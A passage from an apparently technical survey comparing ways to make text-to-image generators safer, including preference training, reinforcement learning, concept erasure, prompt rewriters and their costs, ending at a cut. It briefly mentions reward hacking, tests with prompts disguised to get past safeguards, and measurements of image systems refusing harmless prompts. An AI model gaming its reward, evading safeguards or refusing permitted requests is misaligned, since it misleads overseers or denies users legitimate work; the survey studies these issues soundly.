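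These are all automatic scores. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only for small steps and weakens where the error curves sharply. The margin $\mu$ also needs tuning, and they used 0.9 for this method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.6 on SDXL.

### Preference pairs for safety

*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same loss to enforce a content policy. Its preference pairs need no human judges, because the safe picture is always the preferred one.

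The process starts with 723 harmful concepts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. For each concept, a language model writes prompts that describe a harmful scene, then rewrites each prompt to remove the harm while changing as little else as possible. A prompt for a vet in a blood-soaked apron might become one for a vet in a clean apron. The generator to be trained then draws an image for each prompt. This produced 23,690 pairs, of which 15,690 were for training and the rest for testing.

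The loss uses each pair twice. The first term uses the unsafe prompt, with the safe picture as preferred and the unsafe one as rejected, so the generator should learn to draw something like the clean apron when asked for the bloody one. On its own, this term teaches the generator to ignore its prompt. The second term uses the safe prompt with the same two pictures, so that the generator keeps drawing clean aprons when users ask for them. When Liu and colleagues dropped the second term, the pictures matched harmless captions less well, and the rate of unsafe pictures more than doubled.

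They also tried training the generator to refuse, as a language model might. When the preferred answer was a plain black image, detectors still flagged 21% of the pictures generated from unsafe prompts. The rate was 16% when the preferred answer was the unsafe picture with a warning sign placed over it, and 7% when it was the paired safe picture.

The original weights stay frozen during training. Liu and colleagues train one LoRA per category, because a single adapter has trouble with context, such as telling a harmless knife in a kitchen from one in a scene of harassment. They then combine the seven adapters with a procedure called Co-Merge. It runs 100 unsafe prompts through the generator with each adapter and records which adapter responds most strongly at each position in the network. The adapter that most often has the strongest response at a position supplies the weights there. With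 the merged adapter, 4% to 9% of pictures were flagged, depending on the category, compared with 16% to 22% for one adapter trained on everything. Developers can add the merged adapter permanently to the weights, so it adds no overhead when the generator runs and is harder to detach from a published model.

The main results are shares of pictures that two automatic detectors flagged as unsafe:

| Test prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5, before | After | SDXL, before | After |
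|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the same dataset | 51% | 7% | 49% | 9% |
| I2P, written by people | 36% | 11% | 31% | 8% |
| Unsafe Diffusion, written by people | 52% | 16% | 47% | 11% |

On prompts that attackers had disguised to look innocent, AlignGuard cut the share of flagged pictures from 43–67% to 7–12% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Pictures from harmless prompts got somewhat worse. FID, which measures how far a set of generated pictures is from real photographs (lower is better), rose from 69.8 to 71.0 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 68.9 to 75.2 on SDXL. Larger adapters strengthened both effects. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, raising the adapter rank from 4 to 16 cut flagged pictures from 7% to 3% but raised FID to 77.7.

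Liu and colleagues conclude that more training data helps, but the flagged share did not fall steadily as the data increased. It was 10% with a tenth of the data, 16% with a quarter, 17% with half and 7% with all of it. One training run at each size may not be enough to establish a trend.

### Training against a score

A fixed set of pairs contains only pictures that some generator has already drawn. Reinforcement learning instead has the current generator draw new pictures, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It maximizes

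$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,c)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $R$ is the score for picture $x$ and prompt $c$. The second term is a penalty that grows as the generator's outputs drift from those of the reference model. In the usual arrangement, the generator's weights or an adapter change, while the scorer and the reference model stay fixed.

The score arrives only when the picture is finished, perhaps dozens of denoising steps after the choice that earned it. A widely used method called GRPO handles this by comparing pictures drawn for the same prompt. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) gives the formula for the advantage of picture $i$:

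$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose four portraits of a vet score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training then makes all the denoising steps that led to the last two portraits more likely and those that led to the first two less likely, and it caps the size of each change.

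*CANDOR* points out that a score matters only through how it ranks and spaces pictures for the same prompt, because only comparisons within a group count. A scorer for a content rule might give 1 to an acceptable picture and 0 to a violative one. If all the pictures for a prompt are violative, every advantage is zero, and the generator learns nothing from the score about the prompt on which it does worst. Tiny differences in score, by contrast, are exaggerated. Scores of 0.500, 0.502, 0.504 and 0.506 give the same advantages as the four above, even though the scorer rated the pictures almost equally. Flow-GRPO, the version for flow models, reduces this effect by dividing by the standard deviation of the whole training batch.

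Flow models needed another change because, once the starting noise is set, they follow a fixed path to the picture, with no random steps for training to make more or less likely. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) adds randomness to each step of that path in a way that, in theory, leaves the overall distribution of pictures unchanged. With this method, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.95 on GenEval, the test of objects, colors and positions, after 5,600 training steps. A successor, TempFlow-GRPO, reached 0.97 in 3,800 steps, according to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

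A scorer only approximates what people want, so a generator can raise its score without improving its pictures. Researchers call this reward hacking. The main defense is the drift penalty. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, training with a suitable penalty took longer but reached the same high scores as training without one, and it preserved image quality. Stopping the unpenalized training early did not work as well.

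If the scorer is a neural network, a developer can avoid trial and error by working backwards through the denoising steps to calculate how each weight affects the score. Lamba and colleagues describe two methods that do this, DRaFT and AlignProp. DRaFT raised scores faster than reinforcement learning, but both DRaFT and AlignProp can overfit to the scorer if training runs too long.

Reinforcement learning can also enforce a content policy. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) scores pictures along an unsafe-to-safe direction in the vector space of the image-and-text model CLIP. The developer doesn't have to train a separate model to judge safety, but the policy is only as good as CLIP's associations with the words that define the direction.

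### Suppressing a concept

To suppress a concept, the trainer makes the generator respond to it as though the prompt had named something else. This usually requires neither preference pairs nor a scorer.

An early method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), trains the denoiser so that its noise prediction for an unsafe prompt matches the prediction it would make with no prompt. Unsafe prompts then usually produce a harmless picture with no particular subject. SafeGen, which Hu and colleagues also describe, trains on harmful images paired with pixelated copies, so that unsafe prompts produce mosaics.

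*Gaussian Core LoRA* (2026) uses a safe prompt as the target. For an unsafe prompt $c_u$ and a matching safe one $c_s$, the loss on FLUX, a flow model, is an average of

$$\lVert f_{\theta+\Delta}(x_t, t, c_u) - f_\theta(x_t, t, c_s)\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda_r \lVert f_{\theta+\Delta}(x_t, t, c_s) - f_\theta(x_t, t, c_s)\rVert^2$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the frozen original network and $\Delta$ is the adapter, the only part that changes. The first term trains the new network to treat the unsafe prompt like the safe one. The second, weighted by $\lambda_r$, preserves the original predictions for the safe prompt. Unlike the preference loss, this loss has a fixed target, which is the original network's predictions for the safe prompt. It reaches zero only when the new network's predictions for both prompts match that target, so it can't stay the same if both get worse.

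Other methods calculate the new weights directly. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), for example, solves an equation for them and needs no repeated training steps. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) reports that UCE and the paper's own method each take a few seconds. In the paper's tests of UCE on FLUX, most of the target concepts disappeared, but churches and gas pumps partly survived.

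Removing many concepts at once is much harder. Liu and colleagues trained ESD and UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.5 once with the names of AlignGuard's seven categories and once with all 723 concepts. A higher CLIPScore means that pictures match harmless captions better.

| Method | Removed | Flagged as unsafe | CLIPScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 51% | 33.5 | 69.8 |
| ESD | 7 categories | 22% | 29.6 | 73.0 |
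| ESD | 723 concepts | 10% | 19.0 | 117.3 |
| UCE | 7 categories | 33% | 32.0 | 72.0 |
| UCE | 723 concepts | 2% | 3.1 | 245.4 |
| AlignGuard | 723 concepts | 7% | 32.3 | 71.0 |

UCE with 723 concepts has the lowest rate of unsafe pictures in the table, but only because it no longer draws recognizable pictures of anything. We can therefore conclude little from a retrained generator's safety figure without a quality figure as well.

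The newer *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) tries to avoid this collapse. It first trains a separate expert to remove each concept, much as AlignGuard trains an adapter per category. It then trains a single LoRA to imitate all the experts, adjusting how often each concept appears in training and how much weight it gets. It also adjusts the balance between removing concepts and preserving everything else, based on whichever concept is doing worst.

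### Retraining only the text encoder

Hu and colleagues' SafeText, which trains the encoder and freezes the denoiser, needs no training images, only 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts.

Hu and colleagues use one measure of distance to keep safe prompts in place and another to move unsafe ones away. For safe prompts, they use straight-line distance, so neither the length nor the direction of a vector may change much. For unsafe prompts, they measure only direction, and training turns the new vector towards a right angle with the old one. They chose this after testing changes in direction and length separately. Rotating the vectors of unsafe prompts removed 99.3% of the nudity that a detector found in the pictures, while an equally large change that lengthened the vectors removed 35.7%.

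On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SafeText removed between 98.7% and 99.4% of detected nudity across four sets of unsafe prompts. It also changed the pictures for safe prompts less than the six other methods tested. On LPIPS, which is 0 when two pictures look identical, SafeText scored about 0.21 against the original generator's pictures, and none of the other methods scored below 0.50. LPIPS penalizes any visible difference, even if the new picture is just as good. On SDXL, SafeText removed less of the detected nudity, between 90.2% and 97.3%.

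SafeText's training objective sets how far an unsafe prompt's vector should move but not where it should end up, so the method relies on most other places in the vector space being harmless. AlignGuard instead chooses a safe picture to replace the unsafe one. SafeText's assumption may be reasonable for nudity, the only kind of content Hu and colleagues tested. It is less obviously reasonable for a policy with many categories, where a vector that moves away from one forbidden subject might land near another.

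### Cleaning an autoregressive generator's codebook

Losses built on denoising errors don't carry over directly to autoregressive generators, which don't predict noise. These generators use a codebook, a table that assigns a vector to each image token. After picking a token, the generator looks up its vector and uses it to choose the next token. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) changes only this table.

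The method is for unified multimodal models, which can both draw and interpret pictures. The model draws pictures for a set of prompts, judges which pictures are harmful, and rewrites their prompts into safe versions. The researchers collect the codebook vectors that the model uses for the harmful and safe versions, and average the differences. Since the two versions differ mainly in the harmful content, the average difference should mostly represent that content.

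Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, then finds the few directions that account for most of this difference. The researchers subtract each codebook vector's component along those directions. This makes pictures worse, lowering CLIPScore on harmless captions from 30.5 to 26.1. To repair the damage, they fine-tune the codebook on safe images, but only in directions that contributed almost nothing to the harmful difference, which should keep the harmful content from returning. CLIPScore recovered to 30.2. They then repeat the whole cycle with more examples, which stops helping after about three rounds.

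On the I2P prompts, the share of harmful pictures from Janus-Pro 1B fell from 12% to 4% for sexual content, from 39% to 21% for violence, and from 53% to 32% for shocking content. The method depends on the model's own judgment of what is harmful, so it won't collect examples of any kind of harm the model doesn't recognize. The paper lists this as a limitation.

### What training leaves behind

Training adjusts probabilities using the cases it covers, and its effect on other cases depends on how the generator generalizes. When Liu and colleagues tested AlignGuard on 200 harmful concepts absent from its training, the share of pictures flagged on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 41% to 6%. Narrower training carried over much less. A published version of ESD trained only on nudity still produced flagged pictures for 48% of prompts across the seven categories, compared with 51% for the unmodified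 generator.

Training also doesn't rule out unsafe pictures; it only makes them less likely. At AlignGuard's 7% rate, a user who sends unsafe prompts from the test set gets a flagged picture about once in every 14 tries.

Training does not leave behind a rule that anyone can read. A reader can find the line about gore in SPOT's policy and change it. AlignGuard's policy starts as a list of concepts but ends up as small changes to the generator's weights, and even the category an adapter was trained on is a poor guide to what it does. On prompts about self-harm, the adapter trained on self-harm left 25% of pictures flagged, and the other six adapters all did at least as well. The adapter trained on hate did best, at 16%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the categories share visual features such as blood, but they found the pattern only by generating pictures with every adapter and counting the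 failures.

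## Which works better on the same prompts?

In tests on the same unsafe prompts, the best rewriters led to fewer flagged pictures than the retrained generators did. The evidence is limited because it comes mainly from two papers, both by researchers proposing their own rewriters. Those rewriters could also check the finished picture and try again, while the retrained generators got one attempt. The generators in these tests date from 2022 and 2023.

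### A rewriter that looks at the picture

*Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewrites prompts with a small vision-language model, which is a language model that can also read images. The generator first draws a picture from the user's prompt. The rewriter looks at the prompt and the picture, then either keeps the picture or writes a new prompt for the generator to try. This repeats for a set number of steps. At each step the rewriter sees only the original prompt and the latest picture, so it can't learn from its earlier attempts.

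The rewriter first learned to imitate GPT-4.1's decisions about which pictures to keep and how to rewrite the prompts for the rest. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for safer pictures and for pictures that matched the original prompt, with a bonus for keeping a picture unchanged.

The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 300 prompts from I2P, 50 in each of six categories. A second test used template prompts, which insert different unsafe phrases into fixed sentences. A picture counted as inappropriate if either Q16, a detector for a broad range of offensive content, or NudeNet, a nudity detector, flagged it. The researchers retrained only one generator, using a 2023 method called ESD against 20 terms such as "violence" and "theft". POSI is an older prompt rewriter that doesn't take pictures as input.

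| System | Flagged, I2P | Flagged, template prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unchanged | 49% | 72% |
| ESD | 24% | 70% |
| POSI | 24% | 26% |
| Iterative rewriter, one step | 18% | 23% |
| Iterative rewriter, three steps | 13% | 18% |
| ESD with POSI | 24% | 32% |
| ESD with iterative rewriter, one step | 18% | 18% |
| ESD with iterative rewriter, three steps | 12% | 13% |

On the I2P prompts, ESD did as well as POSI. On the template prompts, ESD barely reduced the number of flagged pictures, while the rewriters cut it by roughly two thirds to three quarters.

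The comparison favored the rewriters, though, because training rewarded both of them for low Q16 scores and ESD had no such training. Reinforcement learning cut the share of I2P pictures flagged after one step of the iterative rewriter from 35% to 18%, and some of that drop may come from learning what Q16 overlooks. Because of this overlap between training and evaluation, Jeon and colleagues also scored pictures with another classifier, but their main figures rely on Q16.

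### Each extra step costs some fidelity

The same paper compares rewriters of two sizes. Similarity is a score from BLIP, an image-and-text model, for how well the final picture matches the user's original prompt. The last column shows how often the rewriter kept a picture.

| Rewriter | Steps | Flagged | Similarity | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POSI | 1 | 24% | 0.230 | – |
| Iterative, 3 billion parameters | 1 | 18% | 0.233 | 8% |
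| Iterative, 3 billion parameters | 2 | 15% | 0.219 | 12% |
| Iterative, 3 billion parameters | 3 | 13% | 0.212 | 15% |
| Iterative, 7 billion parameters | 1 | 19% | 0.245 | 37% |
| Iterative, 7 billion parameters | 2 | 17% | 0.240 | 78% |
| Iterative, 7 billion parameters | 3 | 16% | 0.239 | 89% |

For the smaller rewriter, going from one step to three lowered the flagged share by 5 percentage points and similarity by about 9%. The extra steps improved safety less for the larger rewriter but lowered its similarity by only about 2.5%.

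The last column suggests why. The detectors passed about half of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew from the original prompts, so a rewriter that matched the detectors would leave about half of the prompts unchanged at the first step. The smaller rewriter left 8% unchanged. It was rewriting many prompts whose pictures were already acceptable, and each unnecessary rewrite risked drifting from the request.

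### Using both at once

Adding ESD to the one-step rewriter did not lower the flagged share on I2P, which stayed at 18%. ESD alone roughly halves the flagged share, so if it caught different failures from the rewriter, the combination should have cut the figure to about 9%. The two methods were presumably fixing many of the same prompts, and the pictures that remained were hard for both.

On the template prompts, adding ESD helped the iterative rewriter by 5 percentage points but hurt POSI, raising the share of flagged pictures from 26% to 32%. This may be because POSI learned its rewrites from the responses of an ordinary generator, and ESD changes those responses.

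The rewriter combined better with Safe Latent Diffusion than with ESD. Safe Latent Diffusion steers the denoising steps without changing the prompt or the weights. At its medium setting, it left 29% of the I2P pictures flagged when used alone. Adding one rewriting step reduced the share to 10%, about what we would expect if the two methods' failures were unrelated, and three steps reduced it to 8%, the lowest rate in the comparison. The best combination here therefore involved no retraining, but ESD is an old method, and a newer retrained generator might have combined with the rewriter just as well.

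### SPOT against retrained generators

Lee and colleagues compared more methods when they tested SPOT, their rewriter that searches for a safer prompt and then checks the picture. They used three sets of unsafe prompts: CoProV2, which is AlignGuard's own test set, I2P, and Unsafe Diffusion. The detectors were again Q16 and NudeNet. For harmless prompts they used 3,000 COCO captions and measured CLIPScore (higher is better) and FID (lower is better). These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

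| Method | Type | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | CLIPScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51% | 36% | 52% | 33.4 | 32.3 |
| ESD | Retrained | 22% | 25% | 21% | 27.2 | 34.4 |
| UCE | Retrained | 33% | 30% | 38% | 31.8 | 46.1 |
| AlignGuard | Retrained | 7% | 11% | 16% | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| POSI | Rewriter | 16% | 15% | 19% | 28.5 | 34.3 |
| VALOR | Rewriter | 16% | 18% | 18% | 33.3 | 32.6 |
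| Iterative rewriter | Rewriter | 8% | 8% | 9% | 30.1 | 37.8 |
| SPOT | Rewriter | 4% | 6% | 4% | 33.4 | 32.5 |

SPOT has the lowest flagged share on every set and barely changes the scores on harmless captions. Without SPOT, neither type is clearly better in the table. AlignGuard beats POSI and VALOR on all three sets of unsafe prompts. It is slightly ahead of the iterative rewriter on its own test set and behind it on the other two. Results vary much more within each type than between the best methods of the two types.

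ESD and UCE seem to be weak baselines here. Their rates on CoProV2 match those from AlignGuard's tests, where only the seven category names were removed from the two models. Removing the full list of concepts had ruined their images. AlignGuard is therefore the retrained generator worth comparing with SPOT.

That comparison still isn't equal, because SPOT checks each picture and tries again if it fails, and AlignGuard's generator does neither. If AlignGuard had a perfect checker and one retry, and its failures on I2P were spread evenly across prompts, its flagged share would fall from 11% to about 1%. The real gain would be smaller, since some prompts fail repeatedly and no checker is perfect, but it could easily be larger than the 5 points that separate AlignGuard from SPOT. SPOT also enforces a much stricter policy than the detectors do.

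SPOT still performed best on newer generators. On SDXL, 2% to 4% of its images were flagged across the three sets, compared with 6% to 9% for the iterative rewriter and 8% to 11% for AlignGuard.

### Comparisons without a text rewriter

Three other papers compare several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. None includes a rewriter that produces readable text, but they still show how much a method's result depends on the baseline chosen.

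Jing and colleagues compared PromptSafe, their learned prompt vectors, with retrained generators. Their unsafe prompts covered sexual, violent, political and disturbing content, and they used a classifier from the Unsafe Diffusion project to evaluate the images.

| Method | Sexual | Political | Average of four categories | CLIPScore, harmless captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 32.8% | 38.2% | 26.6 |
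| UCE | 13.9% | 17.4% | 11.1% | 25.2 |
| SafeGen | 2.5% | 32.3% | 13.4% | 24.6 |
| PromptSafe | 2.0% | 4.5% | 2.4% | 26.3 |

PromptSafe does far better than SafeGen on average, but most of its lead comes from categories that SafeGen was never meant to handle. SafeGen's training targets sexual images, while PromptSafe uses a separate learned vector for each of the four categories. On sexual images, the two are almost level. The percentages fit about 200 pictures per category, which would make the difference a single picture. The classifier that scored the results had also screened the rewrites used to train PromptSafe, so the scoring wasn't independent of PromptSafe's training.

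Hu and colleagues tested only nudity, and some older methods came close to SafeText's removal rate of about 99%. SafeGen removed 89% to 98%, depending on the prompts. AdvUnlearn, which also retrains the encoder, removed 89% to 97%, and ESD removed 80% to 87%. SafeText had a clearer advantage on harmless prompts, but part of that may be because the researchers ran SafeGen at its strongest setting, which probably increased its side effects.

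Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested SafePatch in *Beyond the Safety Tax*. SafePatch freezes the generator's original weights and attaches a trained copy of part of the denoiser. This copy adds a correction to each noise prediction. Like a LoRA, SafePatch counts as weight-level alignment.

| Method | Flagged, I2P | CLIPScore, harmless captions | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 31.3 | 25.2 |
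| ESD | 20% | 30.4 | 24.6 |
| SafeGen | 11% | 30.6 | 30.0 |
| SafePatch | 7% | 31.5 | 24.9 |

Meng and colleagues write that the other methods remain around 20%, but their results show 11% for SafeGen and 12% for Safe Latent Diffusion. SafePatch therefore leads SafeGen by 4 points, rather than the 13 implied by the 20% figure.

The gap widened on violent prompts disguised to get past safeguards. Detectors flagged 96% of the pictures from the original generator, 91% from SafeGen, 86% from ESD and 24% from SafePatch. SafeGen and ESD did much better on disguised prompts for nudity, at 24% and 21%, though SafePatch was still lower at 6%. Here too, an average over several kinds of content poorly describes a method that targets one of them.

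### The same method gives different results in different papers

Three of these papers ran ESD on prompts from I2P and used Q16 and NudeNet to judge the pictures. Their results differ, even though they should be similar.

| Paper | Generator | Flagged without ESD | Flagged with ESD | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 49% | 24% | 51% |
| Lee and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36% | 25% | 31% |
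| Meng and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 27% | 20% | 26% |

The papers used different selections of prompts and possibly different detector thresholds and versions of ESD. ESD's effect on harmless captions varies even more, lowering CLIPScore by 6.2 points in the SPOT paper and 0.9 in the SafePatch paper. Meng and colleagues even report two rates for unmodified Stable Diffusion 2.1 on I2P, 24% in their main comparison and about 15% in a later test.

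Detectors also make mistakes, which matter more when the share of flagged pictures is small. In one test with disguised prompts, the detectors flagged 9% of SafePatch's pictures, but Meng and colleagues looked through them and found none that were unsafe. If the detectors make even half as many mistakes elsewhere, much of the difference between AlignGuard's 7% and SPOT's 4% on CoProV2 could be detector error. The difference between either method and an unmodified generator's 51% is clearly real.

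For these reasons, comparing a rewriter's score from one paper with a retrained generator's score from another is close to meaningless. Comparisons within a paper are better, but the researchers usually know how to get the best results from their own method and use the others without tuning them.

### What harmless requests lose

Rewriters start with an advantage on harmless prompts, because they can pass them through unedited, but many make poor use of it. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the rewriters that left more COCO captions unchanged also had higher CLIPScores:

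| Rewriter | Captions unchanged | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| SPOT | 97.7% | 33.4 |
| VALOR | 92.4% | 33.3 |
| Iterative rewriter | 54.9% | 30.1 |
| POSI | 25.9% | 28.5 |

AlignGuard, which changes the generator for every prompt, scored 32.3. A user with an ordinary request would therefore lose less with AlignGuard than with POSI or the iterative rewriter, and even less with VALOR or SPOT. A method's ability to identify which prompts need intervention seems to matter most.

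Jing and colleagues found the same pattern with their learned vectors. When they removed the classifier that adjusts the vectors' strength and applied the vectors in full to every prompt, CLIPScore fell from 26.3 to 22.6 and the share of unsafe pictures rose.

COCO captions describe everyday scenes, so they are easy to recognize as harmless. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with 4,600 prompts that look harmful but aren't, such as a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in Minecraft. On a sample of these prompts, the ChatGPT version of DALL·E 3 refused 52%, FLUX1.1-Pro 36%, Imagen 3 29%, DALL·E 3 through its API 19%, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 2%.

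Systems that refused fewer harmless prompts also tended to be less safe. The ChatGPT version of DALL·E 3 either refused or drew something safe for 83% of harmful prompts, compared with 20% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. But for illegal activities, the ChatGPT version refused a larger share of harmless prompts (74%) than harmful ones (67%).

These numbers mostly reflect outer filters, because Cheng and colleagues excluded generators with fine-tuned safety training and tried to switch off DALL·E 3's rewriter. They also selected prompts that another model often refused, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. The study is still relevant to the comparison, because a filter that refuses a harmless prompt leaves the user with no picture, whereas a rewriter or a retrained generator usually produces one that lacks only part of what the user wanted.

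Cheng and colleagues then asked a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rewrite the harmless prompts so that the systems would accept them. For prompts related to illegal activities, the refusal rate fell from 74% to 3% for the ChatGPT version of DALL·E 3 and from 73% to 46% for FLUX1.1-Pro. But human reviewers found that only 44% of these rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, compared with 66% of the rewritten prompts related to sexual content.

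Some rewrites added a safe context, such as an educational purpose, and generally kept the prompt's meaning. Others replaced sensitive words with neutral ones and often lost the meaning. These rewrites were meant to get harmless prompts past a filter, so the percentages don't measure how often a policy rewriter distorts a request. But a policy rewriter also relies on replacing sensitive words, and it is most likely to misjudge the user on prompts like these.

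An older experiment, led from Berkeley, shows that rewriting prompts can make results worse even when no content rule is involved. Its 1,891 participants wrote prompts to reproduce a target picture. DALL·E 3 matched the target better than DALL·E 2, but automatic rewriting cut its advantage by nearly 58%. Someone trying to match a particular picture already knows what should be in it, so any detail the rewriter invents is likely to be wrong. People with a vague idea may welcome the same details, so the result applies best to users who know what they want.

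### Which pictures people prefer

The main results in these safety comparisons come from automatic judges, so they don't show whether people would prefer pictures from a tuned rewriter or a tuned generator. The separate results for taste don't show this either, because POET's win rates come from GPT-4o's comparisons with DALL·E 3, while the results for Diffusion-DPO include ImageReward scores on other generators and prompts.

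A fair test would start from one generator and use the same preference data to train a prompt rewriter, a weight adapter, and both together. People would choose between the pictures without knowing which system made each one. Short, vague prompts should favor the rewriter, which can add missing details, while long, precise ones should favor the tuned generator.

### From Stable Diffusion 1.4 to current generators

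Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, encodes prompts with CLIP, and its training data contained a lot of sexual material. Current generators often use a language model as the encoder and train on long captions and filtered images. The flagged shares in this section are therefore weak evidence of what a 2026 generator would produce.

Filtering can also change which kinds of content cause problems. In Jing and colleagues' tests, Stable Diffusion 2.1, retrained on filtered data, produced fewer unsafe pictures for sexual prompts than version 1.4 (49% compared with 73%) but slightly more for political prompts (36% compared with 33%). A ranking based mainly on nudity might not hold after such a change.

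Rewriters have some advantages in moving to a new generator. The iterative rewriter's training pictures all came from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Before reinforcement learning, it left 31% of I2P pictures flagged on that version after three steps, and 30% on versions 2.0 and 2.1. These versions are closely related, so this was an easy test. Newer generators also follow detailed prompts more closely, which should make a rewrite's effects more predictable, but they would also reproduce any harmful detail the rewriter missed more faithfully.

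Retraining must be repeated for each new generator, and its results are less predictable. SafeText removed less nudity on SDXL than on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and changed harmless pictures more, with LPIPS rising from about 0.21 to about 0.31. SafePatch, however, did well on SDXL with a newly trained patch, which cut the share of images flagged on I2P from 12.4% to 0.8% and lowered CLIPScore only from 34.6 to 34.4. Methods that depend on the structure of the older denoisers may need to be redesigned for flow models and have no direct equivalent in autoregressive models.

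The finding most likely to carry over is that a method does less damage if it leaves harmless prompts alone, because this doesn't depend on how the generator works. Rewriters' lead is much less secure. On CoProV2, the flagged share fell from 22% with ESD (2023) to 7% with AlignGuard (2024) among weight-level methods, and from 16% with POSI (2024) to 4% with SPOT (2026) among rewriters. Both drops are several times the 3-point gap between AlignGuard and SPOT, so one good new method of either kind could change the order.

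## What does each approach cost to build, run and change?

A developer pays for alignment before launch, each time the service generates an image, and whenever the policy changes. Prompt rewriters cost more to run than retrained generators but less to change. Which is cheaper overall depends mainly on how many images the service generates between policy changes.

### Before the first picture

*Z-Image* (2025) puts the full training of a 6-billion-parameter generator at 314,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, at a cost of just under $630,000. That is about $2 per GPU-hour, which can be used to roughly convert other projects' hours into dollars, although chips differ in price and speed.

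Aligning a finished generator takes a tiny fraction of that. Liu and colleagues trained each of AlignGuard's seven safety adapters on a single Nvidia 5880 Ada in about two hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5 or 18 hours for SDXL. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, which gives one generator different limits for different users, needed eight RTX 4090 cards for 6 hours with Stable Diffusion 1.5 or 42 hours with SDXL.

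Lin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *PE-OPSD*, trained the effect of a rewriter into the generator itself. Their costs are especially useful here, because the rewriter and the training aim at the same result. A student copy of the generator receives the user's short prompt $c$, and a teacher copy receives the refined prompt $r(c)$. The student starts to draw. At each partly finished stage $x_t$, training compares the directions in which the two copies would go next, and minimizes

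$$\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - v_{\bar\theta}(x_t, t, r(c)) \rVert^2$$

with a weight for each step. Here $v$ is the direction that a flow model predicts, and the teacher's weights $\bar\theta$ are a slowly moving average of the student's. The student learns to respond to the short prompt as though it had read the long one. The developer then discards the teacher and the rewriter.

Z-Image-Turbo, a faster version of Z-Image, scored 0.74 on GenEval with short prompts and 0.85 when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote them. After the training, it scored 0.86 with short prompts. Some of the training prompts came from GenEval's own training set, which gave the trained generator an advantage over the rewriter. On T2I-CompBench++, which uses other kinds of prompts, training raised the score only from 0.53 to 0.56. Lin and colleagues measured faithfulness to the prompt and visual appeal, not safety.

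These are the computing costs of training, with the AlignGuard rows covering all seven adapters:

| Method | Generator | Hardware | GPU-hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignGuard | Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.9 billion parameters) | One 5880 Ada | 14 | $28 |
| AlignGuard | SDXL (2.6 billion) | One 5880 Ada | 126 | $252 |
| Personalized Safety Alignment | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Eight RTX 4090s | 48 | $96 |
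| Personalized Safety Alignment | SDXL | Eight RTX 4090s | 336 | $672 |
| PE-OPSD | Z-Image-Turbo (6 billion) | 8 to 32 A100s | 32–128 | $64–256 |
| PE-OPSD | Z-Image (6 billion) | 8 to 32 A100s | 109–435 | $218–870 |

The last two rows are ranges because Lin and colleagues give the hours for each run but not how many of their machines it used. No row includes failed runs or engineers' salaries, which probably cost far more than the successful run.

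Making example pictures for training can also take longer than the training itself. Lin and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on Z-Image. This method needs finished example pictures, which took 27.5 hours to make, while training on them took 0.9 hours. PE-OPSD needs no finished pictures, so it took less time overall (13.6 hours), even though each training step was much slower. Text prompts are cheap to generate. GPT-4.1-mini wrote prompts for Personalized Safety Alignment at a listed cost of $0.15 per thousand, or about $7 for 44,100.

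Checking whether the training worked takes more compute and labor. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared a generator trained by reinforcement learning with the original version. The main study used about 100 A100 GPU-hours, worth perhaps $200, to generate 258,048 images. Three people also made 6,371 judgments, which would take about 18 hours in total at a guessed ten seconds each.

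The human checks were necessary because the automatic judges disagreed. For each prompt, Bhatnagar compared one image from the trained generator with the best of 16 from the original, as picked by a vision-language model. In the first human check, the original was 5.5 percentage points behind. The gap was about twice that when measured with a judge built on an object detector, and there was no gap when measured with a vision-language judge. A developer who relied on either judge alone could easily have misjudged whether the training was worth paying for.

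An off-the-shelf rewriter needs testing but no training. A trained rewriter can cost more than a safety adapter. Chen and colleagues trained POET's general rewriter for six rounds of 10,000 requests, which required 300,000 pictures and 3.6 million comparisons by a 72-billion-parameter judge. If each comparison took one GPU-second, the judging alone would take 1,000 GPU-hours, or $2,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. A company can spread this cost over several generators, because POET's rewriters transfer between them.

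### Each additional picture

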